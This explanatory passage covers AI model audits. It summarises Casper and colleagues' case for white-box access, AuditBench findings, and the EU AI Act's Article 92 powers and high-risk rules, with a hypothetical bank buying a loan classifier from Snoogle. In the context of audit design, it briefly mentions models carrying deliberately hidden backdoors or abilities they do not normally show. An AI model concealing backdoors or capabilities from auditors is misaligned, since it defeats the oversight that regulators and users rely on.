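In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Queries show only how a model behaves on the inputs the auditor tries. With the weights, an auditor can also calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, examine internal activations, and train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. They also wanted auditors to see other information, such as the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They suggested that auditors could run their tools on the developer's servers, without taking the weights away, to protect trade secrets.

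The two games with human teams support this argument. AuditBench complicates it, because its best tools required only more control over the prompt. A provider can offer that control without revealing anything secret, so auditors can reasonably demand it as a minimum. When somebody has deliberately hidden a backdoor, genuine training records can be more useful than the weights.

The European Union's AI Act empowers the European Commission to access general-purpose models, which include large language models, and the Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026. It can first demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a provider complies with the Act, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, it can either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows it to request access through programming interfaces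 or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 doesn't mention weights. Its phrase about technical means seems broad enough to include them, but a provider could argue that a query interface is sufficient. The power belongs to the Commission, so independent researchers can use it only if the Commission appoints them.

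A classifier that decides whether people get loans falls under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which did not yet apply in late 2026. Under those rules, national authorities will get full access to the documentation and to the training and testing data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. The bank that buys the classifier gets instructions for using it but no right to inspect the weights, so it would have to negotiate that right in its contract with Snoogle.
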